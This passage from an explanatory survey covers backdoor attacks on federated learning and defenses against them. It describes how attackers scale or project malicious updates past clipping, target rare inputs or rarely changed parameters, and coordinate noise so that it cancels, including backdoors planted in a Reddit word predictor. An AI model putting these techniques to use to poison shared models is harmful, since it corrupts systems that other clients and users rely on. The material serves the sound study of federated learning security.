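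In another set of experiments, the attacker controlled a fixed share of all clients and took part whenever the server happened to choose one of them. On CIFAR-10, replacement with 1 percent of clients did as well over 100 rounds as data poisoning with 20 percent. On Reddit, 0.01 percent was enough for an average backdoor accuracy of 50 percent, which is about eight of 80,000 clients. (For comparison, the word predictor got only about 19 percent of ordinary words right.)

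To match this, data poisoning would need 400 clients according to the paper's introduction, or 2.5 percent of clients (about 2,000) according to its results section. Model replacement needed at least 50 times fewer clients by either figure.

### How long the backdoor lasts

After the attack, honest clients keep training the model and gradually overwrite the backdoor. Bagdasaryan and colleagues followed the model for 95 rounds after a one-round attack and found that some backdoors lasted longer than others. The striped-wall backdoor outlasted the green-car one, probably because green cars resemble more of the honest clients' images. One of the weaker word backdoors, which completed "like driving" with "Jeep", stayed effective for more than 20 rounds. Backdoors with rare trigger sentences lasted longer. Word embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent individual words, make up 94 percent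 of the word model's parameters, and a client changes only the embeddings of words in its own data.

On CIFAR-10, backdoor accuracy fell after the attack and then rose again without further poisoning. A proposed explanation is that the attacker trained with small steps and found a backdoored model very close to the old one. Honest clients' larger steps then moved the model away from that point, but the attack had already shifted it toward a region where many models have the backdoor.

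How long a backdoor lasts also depends on when it is planted. Word backdoors planted in the first rounds, when honest updates were large and pointed the same way, soon disappeared. Backdoors planted after round 1,000 of 10,000 tended to last a long time.

The server's step size, η, may have helped the image attack. *BackFed* (Dao, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) compared step sizes in repeated attacks with a fixed pixel pattern. With a larger η, the model learned the backdoor faster but also forgot it faster once the attack stopped. The backdoor lasted longer at η = 0.1, and the original CIFAR-10 experiment used the equivalent of that value.

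The published lifetime of a backdoor also depends heavily on the honest clients' training settings. Lachnit and Karame (2025), in *On Hyperparameters and Backdoor-Resistance in Horizontal Federated Learning*, examined A3FL, an attack that adjusts its trigger to the model's expected changes. In the original A3FL experiments, the honest clients' learning rate dropped sharply just as the attack began. With a constant rate, the backdoor stayed above 50 percent accuracy for up to 79 percent less time, though main-task accuracy also fell by up to 9.7 percent. Tuning several settings together cut that time by 98.6 percent and lowered main-task accuracy by 2.9 points.

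Attackers can also target parameters that honest clients rarely change. In *Neurotoxin* (Zhang, Panda and colleagues, 2022), the attacker uses the previous round's combined update to find the small share of parameters that changed most, and leaves those unchanged. On Reddit data, an ordinary backdoor's accuracy fell below 50 percent 11 rounds after the attacker stopped, compared with 67 rounds for the Neurotoxin backdoor.

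### The boosting attack and a dispute

Bhagoji, Chakraborty and colleagues (2018), in *Analyzing Federated Learning through an Adversarial Lens*, developed a similar attack in which the malicious client multiplies, or boosts, its update. In their main experiment, one of ten clients was malicious and took part in every round. To make the global model classify one picture of a sandal as a sneaker, this client trained on the picture with the wrong label and multiplied the resulting update by ten. After three rounds, the global model was highly confident in the wrong answer, and it still learned to classify other clothing well. Adding 1,000 mislabeled copies of the picture to the client's data, without boosting, had no effect.

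The boosted update was easy to detect, because the malicious client's own model was much less accurate than the global one. Bhagoji and colleagues therefore added two terms to the attacker's loss:

λ·L_target + L_own + ρ·‖Δ_m − Δ_prev‖

L_target is the error on the attacker's chosen inputs, measured against the wrong labels. L_own is the error on the client's ordinary data. The last term keeps the client's update, Δ_m, close to the other clients' average update from the previous round, Δ_prev. The factor λ boosts only the malicious part. With this loss, the client's model passed an accuracy check in 10 of 15 rounds.

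The attack's final version, alternating minimization, passed in almost every round by handling the aims in turn. The client takes a step toward the wrong label, boosts that step, then takes ten steps to restore ordinary accuracy and bring its update closer to other clients' updates. It repeats this until both parts of the loss are low.

The two groups disagree about whose attack is stronger. Bhagoji and colleagues say that replacement boosts the whole update and doesn't work before the model has converged. Bagdasaryan and colleagues reply, in a later version of their paper, that boosting makes the model lose the backdoor, so the attacker has to take part in every round. They also say that the boosting attack changes the model's output for one random image instead of a whole class of scenes, and that it fails to converge on large networks.

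Each side's experiments support part of the other's criticism. When Bhagoji and colleagues used 100 clients and selected ten per round, the backdoor was missing after some rounds with only honest clients. Replacement produced short-lived backdoors when the attack came early, although Bagdasaryan and colleagues maintain that it can work in any round. The basic multiplication is the same in both attacks, since with equal weights and η = 1 the boost of ten is n/η. The attacks differ mainly in what the attacker trains before multiplying. Replacement suits an attacker who may get only one chance at a nearly finished model, while boosting in every round suits a small group of institutions, where the same clients always return.

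### Clipping long updates

Robust aggregation rules vary in how well they protect against model replacement. Krum applies one client's update without averaging, so an attacker doesn't need to scale it by n/η. Bhagoji and colleagues scaled the malicious update by a factor of only two, and Krum selected it in 26 of 40 rounds. The coordinate-wise median limits the effect of a scaled update, but in a test without attackers it lowered the Reddit model's accuracy from 19.3 to 16.2 percent.

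Sun, Kairouz and colleagues (2019), in *Can You Really Backdoor Federated Learning?*, kept averaging and limited the length of each update instead. Norm clipping with a limit M changes the server's formula to

w_new = w + (η/n) · Σ_i Δ_i / max(1, ‖Δ_i‖/M)

The server shrinks any update longer than M to length M, keeping its direction, and leaves the others unchanged. One client can then move the model by at most ηM/n. In the ten-client example with M = 0.05, the honest updates stay the same, but the attacker's update shrinks from 3 to 0.05, so the new model is 0.506 instead of 0.801.

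The server can also add Gaussian noise to each parameter to mask what remains of the malicious change. Clipping and noise are used together to provide differential privacy, a formal limit on how much a model reveals about any one person. Sun and colleagues call their method weak differential privacy because it adds too little noise for a useful privacy guarantee.

They tested it on handwritten digits from 3,383 people, with 30 clients per round. The attacker wanted the model to read the sevens of 30 particular writers as ones. Unlike in the earlier experiments, honest clients could have correctly labeled examples of the same sevens. Sun and colleagues also assumed that the attacker knew M, and gave it a way to train inside the limit:

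1. Divide M by the boost factor n/η, which is 30 here, to get the longest change allowed before boosting.
2. Train on the backdoor and ordinary examples for a while.
3. If the model is now farther from w than that length, pull it back to the limit, then continue training.
4. Multiply the final change by 30 and send it.

The result is never longer than M, so clipping has no effect on it. This method is called projected gradient descent. Before boosting, the attacker's change can have a length of at most 0.1 with a limit of 3, or 0.33 with a limit of 10.

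With one attacker in every round, or 3.3 percent of clients, limiting update length to 3 stopped even this attack and barely affected ordinary accuracy. In most rounds, 90 percent of honest updates were shorter than 2, so the limit rarely shortened them. A limit of 5 was too loose alone but worked with added noise of 0.025 per parameter. The paper's text gives this number as the variance, but a figure caption gives it as the standard deviation, which would mean much less noise. Even without a defense, the attack weakened once fewer than 1 percent of clients were malicious. It also became harder as the attacker targeted more writers.

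Bagdasaryan and colleagues had reached a less favorable conclusion about clipping and noise. In their Reddit test with 1,000 clients per round, an attacker controlling 50 of those clients could still plant some backdoors by scaling its updates up to the server's limit on their length. At a limit of 15, five of the ten trigger sentences needed longer updates than the server allowed. Settings strict enough to stop the attack entirely also made the word predictor much less accurate. The two papers' results are compatible, since Bagdasaryan's attacker controlled a larger share of the clients in each round and the tasks differed. Neither paper gives a general method for choosing the limit M or the amount of noise.

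### Many small steps within the limit

Clipping limits how far a client can move the model in one round, but an attacker who takes part in many rounds can accumulate small changes. In the ten-client example, an attacker whose update is clipped to 0.05 moves the model by 0.005 per round. It would need 60 rounds to move the model by 0.30, assuming the honest clients' updates did not offset the change.

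Dao and colleagues compared the two situations in experiments where the attacker controlled 10 percent of clients. In the repeated attack, malicious clients trained on images with a fixed pixel pattern whenever the server selected them, for 300 rounds, and did not scale their updates. The attack success rates were:

| Attack | Images | Averaging | Norm clipping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replacement in one round | CIFAR-10 | 99.4% | 0.0% |
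| Replacement in one round | Handwritten characters | 87.6% | 0.5% |
| Repeated, unscaled | CIFAR-10 | 58.2% | 48.9% |
| Repeated, unscaled | Handwritten characters | 65.2% | 66.9% |

Clipping stopped replacement completely but had little effect on the repeated attack, whose updates were of ordinary length. Against A3FL's optimized triggers on CIFAR-10, clipping lowered the attack's success rate only from 96.9 to 90.0 percent.

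An attacker can do better by making every malicious update exactly as long as the limit allows. In *Hammer and Anvil*, Fenaux, Wang and colleagues (2025) replace the malicious update u with M·u/‖u‖, where M is the limit. With one malicious client out of 20, this gave an attack success rate of 90.5 percent on CIFAR-10 and left ordinary accuracy at 87.9 percent. They found that one such client was enough for the attack to succeed at any limit that still let the model learn.

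That seems to contradict Sun and colleagues, who found that a limit of 3 stopped the attack when one client in every group of 30 was malicious. The attacker's share was smaller there, and the honest clients had correct examples of the targeted digits, which helped them repair the damage. Sun and colleagues also acknowledged that an attacker who planned over several rounds could do better than theirs. Clipping can therefore work for a particular task and a small share of attackers, but the later experiments show that it doesn't work in general.

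Noise can even help attackers in systems where each client adds it to its own gradients to hide its data from the server. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) found in *Your Privacy My Cloak* that an attacker who follows this procedure weakens its own backdoor but also becomes harder to detect. Their attack, RING, replaces the random noise with disturbances that cancel when the server combines the malicious clients' updates. In a simple case with two attackers, one sends b + r and the other b − r, where b is the backdoor update and r looks like privacy noise. Each update looks ordinary, but their sum is 2b. RING reached an average attack success rate of 90.3 percent against six defenses that filter or group updates. Attackers cannot cancel the noise this way if the server adds it after combining the updates, as in the method of Sun and colleagues.

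## Backdoors on rare inputs

Honest clients can erase a backdoor by training on similar inputs with correct labels. An attacker can largely avoid this by choosing inputs that those clients almost never have. Wang, Sreenivasan and colleagues called these inputs edge cases in *Attack of the Tails* (2020). An edge case could plausibly turn up in use, and an unpoisoned model would normally classify it correctly. Formally, every input in a p-edge-case set has a probability of at most p, where p is small but above zero.

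Wang and colleagues excluded inputs from outside the data distribution (p = 0) because they are easier to detect. But *Mingling with the Good to Backdoor Federated Learning* (2025) describes backdoors on a class missing from all honest data as probably the stealthiest kind, since developers would not think to test for them. Both may be right, because the first argument is about automatic detectors and the second is about what people choose to test.

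A NeurIPS reviewer of Wang and colleagues' *Attack of the Tails* (2020) asked how edge cases differ from earlier semantic backdoors, such as cars with racing stripes. The two overlap heavily, since Bagdasaryan and colleagues had also kept the striped cars out of honest clients' data, but Wang and colleagues made rarity the basis of the attack.

### Choosing the examples

To find rare inputs, the attacker runs ordinary examples through a trained model, records the outputs of the last layer, and fits a mixture of Gaussians to them, one for each class. A candidate input counts as rare if it has a low probability under this mixture. Handwritten sevens from old Swedish church records, for example, scored far lower than the digits in a standard dataset. The same reviewer objected that almost any outside data would score low, so the test doesn't establish that an input is plausible, and the attacker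 has to judge that separately.

Wang and colleagues tried five tasks:

| Task | Clients | Clients per round | Rare inputs | Attacker's output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 photos | 200 | 10 | Southwest Airlines planes | truck |
| Handwritten digits | 3,383 | 30 | Swedish sevens | 1 |
| ImageNet photos | 1,000 | 10 | people in traditional Cretan costume | a random class |
| Sentiment of tweets | 1,948 | 10 | praise for the film director Yorgos Lanthimos | negative |
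| Next word on Reddit | 80,000 | 100 | sentences about Athens | an unflattering word |

(For Reddit, an appendix gives ten clients per round instead of 100.)

The attacks needed few examples. For CIFAR-10, the researchers downloaded 245 photos of Southwest Airlines planes and rotated them to make 784 training and 196 test images. For digits, the attacker mixed 66 images of Swedish sevens with 100 ordinary images.

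### Three versions of the attack

In the first version, the attacker only poisons data. It mixes mislabeled rare examples with ordinary ones and trains with unmodified software. Too few rare examples make the backdoor weak, while ordinary examples keep the attacker's update closer to those from honest clients.

In the second version, the attacker trains on the same mixture but uses projected gradient descent to stay within a chosen distance of the global model. On CIFAR-10, the server clipped updates to a length of 2 and the attacker used the same limit, so clipping never changed its update. That limit was too large to get past Krum, Multi-Krum and the geometric median, so against them the attacker used a smaller one and reduced it further as training went on. Pulling the model back within the limit every ten steps worked better than at every step.

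The third version also scales up the update, as in model replacement, so the attacker has to train within a much smaller distance. On CIFAR-10, the distance was 0.1 against clipping and 0.083 against the other rules.

### Results against clipping and robust rules

In most experiments, one malicious client took part in every tenth round, for 500 rounds. It supplied one update in 100 on CIFAR-10 and one in 300 on digits. On ImageNet it took part in every fourth round, or one update in 40. The defense experiments covered the photos, digits and tweets, with these results for CIFAR-10 and tweets:

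| Defense | Poisoned data only | Projected gradient descent |
|---|---|---|
| Norm clipping | backdoor succeeds | backdoor succeeds |
| Geometric median | backdoor succeeds | backdoor succeeds |
| Multi-Krum | stopped on photos, succeeds on tweets | backdoor succeeds |
| Krum | stopped | backdoor succeeds |

Krum could even strengthen the attack, because if it selects a malicious update, it applies that update without averaging it with others. Adding enough noise to the global model stopped the backdoor but also lowered accuracy on ordinary inputs.

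Attackers who appeared less often needed longer to plant the backdoor, but still made progress when they took part only once in 100 rounds. In other tests, the server picked clients at random and the attacker controlled between 0.5 percent (a single client on CIFAR-10) and 5 percent of them.

Rarity helps explain why Sun and colleagues reached a more reassuring conclusion in a similar digit experiment, where honest clients could hold correctly labeled examples of the targeted digits. When Wang and colleagues gave some honest clients correctly labeled rare examples, their attack weakened too, but it remained fairly strong when the attacker held half of the rare examples and about 2 percent of honest clients shared the rest. A reviewer found this surprising, since correct and incorrect labels were equally common, and suggested that how they were spread among clients might explain it.

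Larger networks were easier to backdoor. Halving the width of the CIFAR-10 network made the attack harder, but the smaller network was less accurate on ordinary photos.

### Adversarial examples imply backdoors

Wang and colleagues also proved that, under certain conditions, a model vulnerable to adversarial examples can be backdoored. An adversarial example is an input with a small, carefully chosen change that makes the model give a wrong answer. They proved this by turning the change to the input into a change to the model's weights.

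For example, a model might compute the score 0.8·x₁ + 0.1·x₂ from two inputs and answer "airplane" if the score is positive and "truck" if it is negative. An ordinary photo has inputs (1, 0) and a score of 0.8. A rare photo has inputs (0, 1) and a score of 0.1. Changing the rare photo to (−0.2, 1) lowers its score to −0.06, so the model answers "truck". An attacker can get the same result on the unaltered rare photo by changing the second weight from 0.1 to −0.06, which leaves the ordinary photo's score at 0.8.

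In a deeper network, the attacker changes one layer, W, in the same way. The new layer W′ has to give its old output on every ordinary example and the adversarial output on every rare one. If these equations have a solution, there is one with

‖W − W′‖ ≤ ε·√m / ρ

where ε is the largest change needed to turn a rare input into an adversarial example, m is the number of rare inputs, and ρ measures how distinct the examples look to that layer. A second bound shows why rare inputs suit the attacker. If the rare photo were (1, 0.1), very close to the ordinary one, the second weight would have to change by 1.6 instead of 0.16 to lower the score by the same amount.

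The theorem requires the examples' activations at that layer to be linearly independent. A layer with 512 inputs can meet this condition for at most 512 examples, while CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images. A reviewer also doubted the condition because activations in real networks are usually highly correlated. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so a network that doesn't meet it may still have a backdoor nearby. The theorem shows that suitable weights exist, but not that an attacker can move the global model to them when the server clips or filters updates.

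### Why detection is hard in general

Wang and colleagues' other theoretical claim is that checking a finished model for backdoors is NP-hard. Their proof reduces the logic problem 3-SAT to this check. In 3-SAT, the task is to decide whether some assignment of true or false to a set of variables satisfies every condition in a list, where each condition requires at least one of three statements about the variables to hold. The proof turns such a list into a neural network that outputs zero everywhere unless a satisfying assignment exists. A method that could always tell whether this network ever outputs anything other than zero would therefore solve 3-SAT, and no known method does so for every list in polynomial time.

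This proof rules out a fast backdoor test that works for every network, unless P = NP. The networks a real server trains don't encode logic puzzles and may be easier to check. The proof also counts any wrong output as a backdoor, so it is about certifying that a model makes no mistakes. A server can pursue a weaker goal by limiting updates during training, or by retraining the model on clean data without finding the backdoor. But unlike the server in the proof, a real server doesn't have a function that gives the correct answer for every input, which makes checking harder.

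Wang and colleagues also constructed a backdoor that a gradient-based search would miss. They used two networks that both output zero everywhere, except that one is positive in a small region. Outside that region the gradients are also zero, so they give the search no direction to follow. The first version of the paper places the backdoor where the average input value is at least 1/2, but with uniformly distributed inputs that region covers half the space. Raising the threshold to 3/4 repairs the argument, because with 1,000 values per input the region then covers less than e^(−125) of the space. One reviewer still questioned the assumption of uniform data, which real photos don't satisfy. Anyone who tested an all-white image would also find this particular backdoor immediately.

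### The cost to honest clients with unusual data

A filter that rejects updates trained on rare inputs also rejects updates from honest clients who have such inputs. Wang and colleagues divided the photos of Southwest planes among the attacker and ten honest clients, who labeled them correctly. Krum never selected an update from any of the eleven. Multi-Krum occasionally accepted one, but only when several of these honest clients appeared in the same round. Adding noise also lowered accuracy more on Southwest planes than on other images.

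In another experiment, 91 honest clients took part in every round, and one of them had 588 additional, correctly labeled photos of planes from WOW, another airline. An attacker spent 50 rounds trying to plant the Southwest backdoor. Krum rejected updates from both the attacker and the client with the WOW photos, so the backdoor stayed weak but the model could not recognize WOW planes. Without a defense, the model was more accurate on that client's data but also learned the backdoor. Wang and colleagues measured fairness by dividing the lowest accuracy on any client's data by the highest, and this ratio was lower with Krum.

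The Krum result exaggerates the problem because Krum uses only one update per round and so ignores most honest clients anyway. The Multi-Krum result is stronger evidence because that rule discards few updates. It is a practical example of how differences in clients' data limit any filter, since the server cannot tell from the updates alone whose labels are correct.

### Hiding in rarely changed parameters

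Neurotoxin applies the idea of rarity to parameters by avoiding those that changed most in the previous round. Excluding about 1 percent of parameters is enough, and excluding many more makes the backdoor too hard to train.

Neurotoxin helps most when the trigger is common. Zhang and colleagues planted backdoors in a word predictor and counted the rounds until backdoor accuracy fell below 50 percent. With a three-word trigger, an ordinary backdoor lasted 78 rounds and a Neurotoxin backdoor 123. With a single common word, the ordinary backdoor lasted 32 rounds and the Neurotoxin backdoor 122. The server clipped updates throughout. In another test, adding noise shortened the Neurotoxin backdoor's lifespan from 70 rounds to 41, a larger proportional drop than the ordinary backdoor's, from 17 to 13. Added noise affects Neurotoxin more because it relies on parameters that honest clients leave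 alone, which have little noise to begin with.

Dao and colleagues later found that Neurotoxin's experiments used the same poisoned data for training and testing. The reported backdoor lifespans may therefore partly reflect memorized examples, though this probably affects the comparison with the ordinary backdoor less. They also found that how long a backdoor lasts depends heavily on whether malicious clients share one dataset, a detail that most papers ignore.

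### Anticipating other users' updates

Wen, Geiping and colleagues (2022), in *Thinking Two Moves Ahead*, had the attacker simulate what honest clients would do after the attack. Starting from a possible malicious update, the attacker computes the next k global models, w_1 to w_k, using its own clean data to stand in for other clients' data. It then adjusts the update to minimize

Σ_i [ L_backdoor(w_i) + L_ordinary(w_i) ]

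over those k models. An update scores well only if the backdoor survives the simulated rounds of honest training. The attacker doesn't need much data for this. It did well with 100 examples when honest clients had 500, but replacing the simulated clients' data with random noise did not work.

In the main test, the attacker took part in 50 or 100 randomly chosen rounds out of the first 500, with ten clients per round and clipping. Training continued to round 2,000. The table gives average backdoor accuracy after the last attack, over five runs:

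| Task | Ordinary attack | With anticipation |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, heterogeneous data | 47.6% | 73.8% |
| CIFAR-10, similar data | 59.4% | 80.6% |
| Reddit | 11.0% | 31.3% |
| Tweets about Lanthimos | 26.9% | 29.9% |

The tweets are the only edge-case inputs in the table, and anticipation improved the backdoor's durability least on them, possibly because honest clients rarely correct the model's behavior on such inputs, which leaves the attacker less to anticipate. Neurotoxin lasted longer than the ordinary attack in this setting, but it was slow to take effect and did worse overall than anticipation. An attacker chosen at random usually can't see the previous round's update, so Wen and colleagues had to estimate the parameters Neurotoxin excludes from the attacker's own data.

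Krum, Multi-Krum and the median stopped the anticipating attack, though they noticeably reduced ordinary accuracy. The trimmed mean reduced accuracy less but only shortened the time the backdoor lasted. The attack needed more rounds when more than 20 clients took part at a time.

### Poisoning only the layers that matter

A backdoor may depend on a small part of the network. In *Backdoor Federated Learning by Poisoning Backdoor-Critical Layers*, Zhuang, Yu and colleagues (2023) find that part by training a clean model and a backdoored copy, then swapping layers between them. They replace each layer of the backdoored model with its clean counterpart, one at a time, and rank the layers by how much the attack success rate falls. Then they copy backdoored layers into the clean model in that order until the backdoor works nearly as well as it did in the backdoored model, which took one layer in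 a five-layer network.

The attacker sends the backdoored version of these layers and fills in the rest with the average of its clients' clean models. It also tests the update against the server's likely defense, using its own models, and poisons fewer layers if the update doesn't pass. With heterogeneous data and 10 percent of clients malicious, the average attack success rate under Multi-Krum on CIFAR-10 rose from 8 to 76 percent in one network and from 4 to 90 percent in another. These attacks used a trigger added to the image, so a backdoor doesn't need rare inputs to get past a filter.

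The choice of layers matters more in some networks than in others. Zhuang and colleagues tested this under FLAME, a defense that groups similar updates, by poisoning randomly chosen noncritical layers instead of the same number of critical ones. FLAME accepted 98.5 percent of these updates, but the attack success rate fell from 84 percent to 3 percent in one network and from 90 percent to 46 percent in the other. The attacker also needs to identify the critical layers repeatedly. An attacker who did so only in the first round reached a success rate of 38 percent under plain averaging.

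### Findings since 2025

Newer backdoors have lasted much longer than the early ones. *SPA* (2025) plants a backdoor by making poisoned inputs resemble the target class in the network's internal features. With three malicious clients and no defense, the backdoor's success rate stayed above 90 percent for more than 900 rounds after a 100-round attack. *On the Security and Privacy of Federated Learning* (2025) describes an earlier attack, Chameleon, that also worked on internal features, using contrastive learning.

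Some backdoors also persist under defenses. In *Enhancing the Effectiveness and Durability of Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning* (2025), malicious clients left training after round 400, with FLAME as the defense. The paper's attack, which adapts its trigger during training, kept a high success rate, while Neurotoxin's gradually declined. *DOPA* (2025) reports that a single malicious client kept the success rate close to 100 percent through 2,000 rounds under a geometric-median rule, and that the attack remained effective for up to 1,200 rounds under the trimmed mean.

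A backdoor's measured lifespan also depends on where researchers set the threshold. In *STAIN-FL* (2026), which studies surveillance systems and context-dependent triggers, backdoor accuracy fell quickly to 40 percent, then lingered below that level for hundreds of rounds. Under plain averaging, one backdoor never settled below 20 percent in the 919 rounds after the attack. By Neurotoxin's 50 percent standard, a backdoor like this would count as gone even though it could still do harm long afterward.

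Fenaux and colleagues argue that filters and robust rules work best when malicious updates are far from honest ones, while retraining on clean data works best when the two are close and the malicious updates have changed the model only a little. This fits the earlier results, in which Krum stopped the CIFAR-10 attack that used only poisoned data but missed the one that stayed close to the global model. Fenaux and colleagues defeated 13 existing defenses with at most four malicious clients out of 20, and often with just one.

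They then combined a filter such as Krum or FLAME with a short period of retraining on the server, using high learning rates and clipped gradients. The best combinations withstood every attack they tried, including one by an attacker who knew the defense and all the honest updates. The server needs clean data for the retraining, in one case 2,000 images, or 4 percent of the total. A sample that small would seldom contain a particular rare input, so retraining would usually have to remove an edge-case backdoor without examples of the input that triggers it. If the filter is Krum, it can still exclude honest clients whose data are unusual.

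## FLTrust and FLAME, which use the server's own data or group similar updates

A server that evaluates updates only by comparing them with one another needs most clients to be honest. FLTrust removes this requirement by using a small, clean dataset held by the server. FLAME still needs an honest majority, but it also clips updates and adds noise to counter malicious updates that get past its filter.

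### FLTrust and the server's own update

In Cao, Fang and colleagues (2020), in *FLTrust*, the server has a root dataset of about 100 examples, which employees can collect and label by hand. In every round, it trains the global model on these examples as a client would and obtains its own update, Δ_0. It then does three things with each client's update:

1. It computes c_i, the cosine of the angle between Δ_i and Δ_0, which is 1 for the same direction, 0 for a right angle and −1 for the opposite direction.
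2. It sets the client's trust score t_i to c_i, or to zero if c_i is negative.
3. It rescales Δ_i to the length of Δ_0.

The combined update is the average of the rescaled updates, weighted by trust score:

Δ = Σ_i t_i · (‖Δ_0‖/‖Δ_i‖) · Δ_i / Σ_i t_i

Suppose a model has two parameters and the server's own update is (1, 0). An honest client sends (2.4, 0.7), one attacker sends the exact reverse, and another sends a huge update:

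| Client | Update | Cosine | Trust score | Rescaled update |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | (2.4, 0.7) | 0.96 | 0.96 | (0.96, 0.28) |
| Reversed | (−2.4, −0.7) | −0.96 | 0 | (−0.96, −0.28) |
| Oversized | (30, −40) | 0.60 | 0.60 | (0.60, −0.80) |

The weighted average is (0.82, −0.14), while the plain average is (10, −13.3). The honest update alone would give (0.96, 0.28), so the oversized update still changes the weighted average's direction, but its length no longer affects the result.

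The server uses its own update only as a reference and doesn't include it in the average. A model trained on the root data alone misclassified 21 percent of handwritten digits, compared with 5 percent for FLTrust, so the clients still contribute most of what the model learns.

### Why a malicious majority doesn't automatically win

Krum and the median follow the majority, but FLTrust compares each update with the server's update Δ_0, so extra attackers cannot change one another's trust scores. Suppose 40 honest updates point exactly along Δ_0, while 60 malicious clients all send the same update at 45 degrees to it. Each malicious update gets a trust score of 0.71, and the combined update moves the model forward by 0.85 of the server's step and sideways by 0.36. With 90 attackers and 10 honest clients, the forward movement falls to 0.75 and the sideways movement rises to 0.61.

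This example overstates FLTrust's robustness, because honest updates in a large model are noisy and may be far from parallel to Δ_0. If their cosine similarity to Δ_0 were only 0.2, an attacker who knew Δ_0 and sent an update at 45 degrees to it would get as much weight as 3.5 honest clients.

Cao and colleagues prove a bound on the distance between the trained model and the best one. They assume a strongly convex loss, one local step per round, and root data from the same distribution as the clients' data. The remaining error grows with √(d/N_0), where d is the number of parameters and N_0 is the number of root examples. With a million parameters and 100 examples, this factor is 100, so the bound guarantees little for a neural network.

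The theorem is stated for any number of malicious clients, but it cannot guarantee convergence if every client is malicious. They could all send updates almost at right angles to Δ_0. Dividing by the tiny sum of their trust scores would restore the combined update to full length, and the model would take a full step every round without getting closer to the optimum.

### Tests of FLTrust

Cao and colleagues tested FLTrust on handwritten digits, clothing, CIFAR-10, tissue images and motion data from the smartphones of 30 people. In most tests there were 100 clients, 20 percent of them malicious, and the attackers knew every honest update. The CIFAR-10 results were:

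| Measure | Averaging | Krum | Trimmed mean | Median | FLTrust |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error, no attack | 16% | 54% | 24% | 25% | 18% |
| Error, Fang's attack on the trimmed mean | 81% | 51% | 72% | 75% | 20% |
| Error, attack designed for FLTrust | 90% | 58% | 69% | 82% | 20% |
| Backdoor success, scaled updates | 100% | 7% | 96% | 96% | 2% |

On every dataset, FLTrust's error under untargeted attacks was at most 4 percentage points above the error of averaging with no attack, and backdoors worked on at most 3 percent of inputs.

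The attack designed for FLTrust puts FLTrust's aggregation formula into the optimization problem by Fang and colleagues. The attackers start with the directions from the trimmed-mean attack, try small random changes, and adjust each direction according to whether the damage grows. FLTrust's error stayed close to normal with up to 60 percent of clients malicious on CIFAR-10 and up to 40 percent on the phone data. For digits with heterogeneous data, the paper gives the limit as 90 percent in one place and "over 40%" in another.

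This evidence is weaker than it looks because the attackers took only 100 random steps per malicious client in a very high-dimensional space, and the resulting attack harmed plain averaging far more than it harmed its intended target. Cao and colleagues acknowledge that stronger attacks may exist. *EnCAgg* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a later attack called SINE, which targets cosine-based defenses by aligning its changes with the directions of honest updates.

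A backdoored update may also point close enough to Δ_0 for FLTrust to accept it. An attacker can produce such an update by training normally on ordinary examples and adding a few mislabeled rare ones. The server's 100 root examples are unlikely to include those rare inputs.

### When the server's data are unrepresentative

In the two-worlds argument, the server cannot tell an honest minority from a malicious one. Root data can settle the question, but they settle it wrongly if they resemble the wrong group. Cao and colleagues tested this by drawing a growing share of the root examples from a single class. A share of 10 percent is representative here, since both datasets have ten classes:

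| Error rate | 10% from one class | 40% | 60% | 80% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, no attack | 5% | 6% | 8% | 11% | 80% |
| Digits, adaptive attack | 6% | 8% | 13% | 90% | 90% |
| CIFAR-10, no attack | 18% | 18% | 21% | 90% | 90% |
| CIFAR-10, adaptive attack | 20% | 27% | 68% | 90% | 90% |

If the server has only images of the digit 1, its update trains the model to label every image "1". Clients with other digits then get low or zero trust scores, and an attacker pushing the model toward "1" gets a high score. Moderate bias in the server's data does little harm, but on CIFAR-10 a root dataset with 80 percent of its images from one class ruined the model even without an attacker.

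The root data must also be clean. A hospital network might ask one trusted member to provide the data, but members whose patients differ from that hospital's would then have less influence on the model.

### FLAME's three steps

A backdoored update can differ from honest ones in direction, in length, or hardly at all. *FLAME* (Nguyen, Rieger and colleagues, 2021) uses a separate step for each case.

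In FLAME's clustering step, the server computes the angle between every pair of clients' models and runs HDBSCAN, an algorithm that finds dense groups without needing the number of groups in advance. With n clients, FLAME accepts only a group of at least n/2 + 1 and discards every client outside it. Only one group can be that large. Older defenses always split the clients into two groups and dropped the smaller one, which removes honest clients when nobody is attacking. Attackers can also fool such a split by having some clients send random models as decoys. The decoys form one group, and the backdoored models end up in the other with the honest ones.

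(FLAME's algorithm compares the clients' whole models, w_i, although the paper argues that attackers cannot affect the angles by scaling their updates. That is true only of angles between the updates themselves.)

**Clipping.** The server shortens any accepted update longer than S, the median length of all n updates. Lengths of 0.8, 0.9, 1.0, 1.1 and 30 give S = 1.0. As long as most clients are honest, S stays within the range of honest lengths, and it falls as honest updates get shorter during training. In tests on network traffic that used a fixed limit instead, a limit of 0.5 stopped the backdoor but reduced accuracy to zero, while a limit of 10 let the backdoor through once at least 35 percent of the attackers' data was poisoned.

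After averaging the clipped updates, the server adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation λ·S to every parameter. Nguyen and colleagues set λ to 0.001 for images and text and 0.01 for network traffic.

### Why each step needs the others

Nguyen and colleagues measured how much noise they needed to remove a backdoor from a model that detects malware in the traffic of household devices. Of the 100 clients, 40 were malicious. Each cell gives the backdoor's success rate, then the accuracy on ordinary traffic:

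| Noise per parameter | Noise only | With clustering | With clustering and clipping |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 100%, 100% | 0%, 80.5% | 0%, 100% |
| 0.08 | 3.5%, 66.7% | 0%, 66.7% | 0%, 100% |
| 0.10 | 0%, 54.2% | 0%, 66.1% | 0%, 87.6% |

Noise alone removed the backdoor only at a level that nearly halved accuracy. With clustering, a tenth of that noise was enough, and clipping restored the lost accuracy.

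Clustering alone is easy to evade. In another test, 80 of 200 clients were malicious, and each poisoned a different share of its data, between 5 and 20 percent. Their models filled the gap between honest and heavily poisoned ones. The backdoor succeeded every time when the server used only clustering, and never when it used all three steps. Clipping without clustering would also leave the attackers too much influence, since 40 malicious clients out of 100 could still supply 40 percent of the average.

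The defense also depends on its settings. When Nguyen and colleagues used an ordinary method to split the updates into two groups, with a fixed clipping limit and fixed noise, the backdoor still worked on 51.9 percent of CIFAR-10 images and the model's accuracy was only 60.2 percent.

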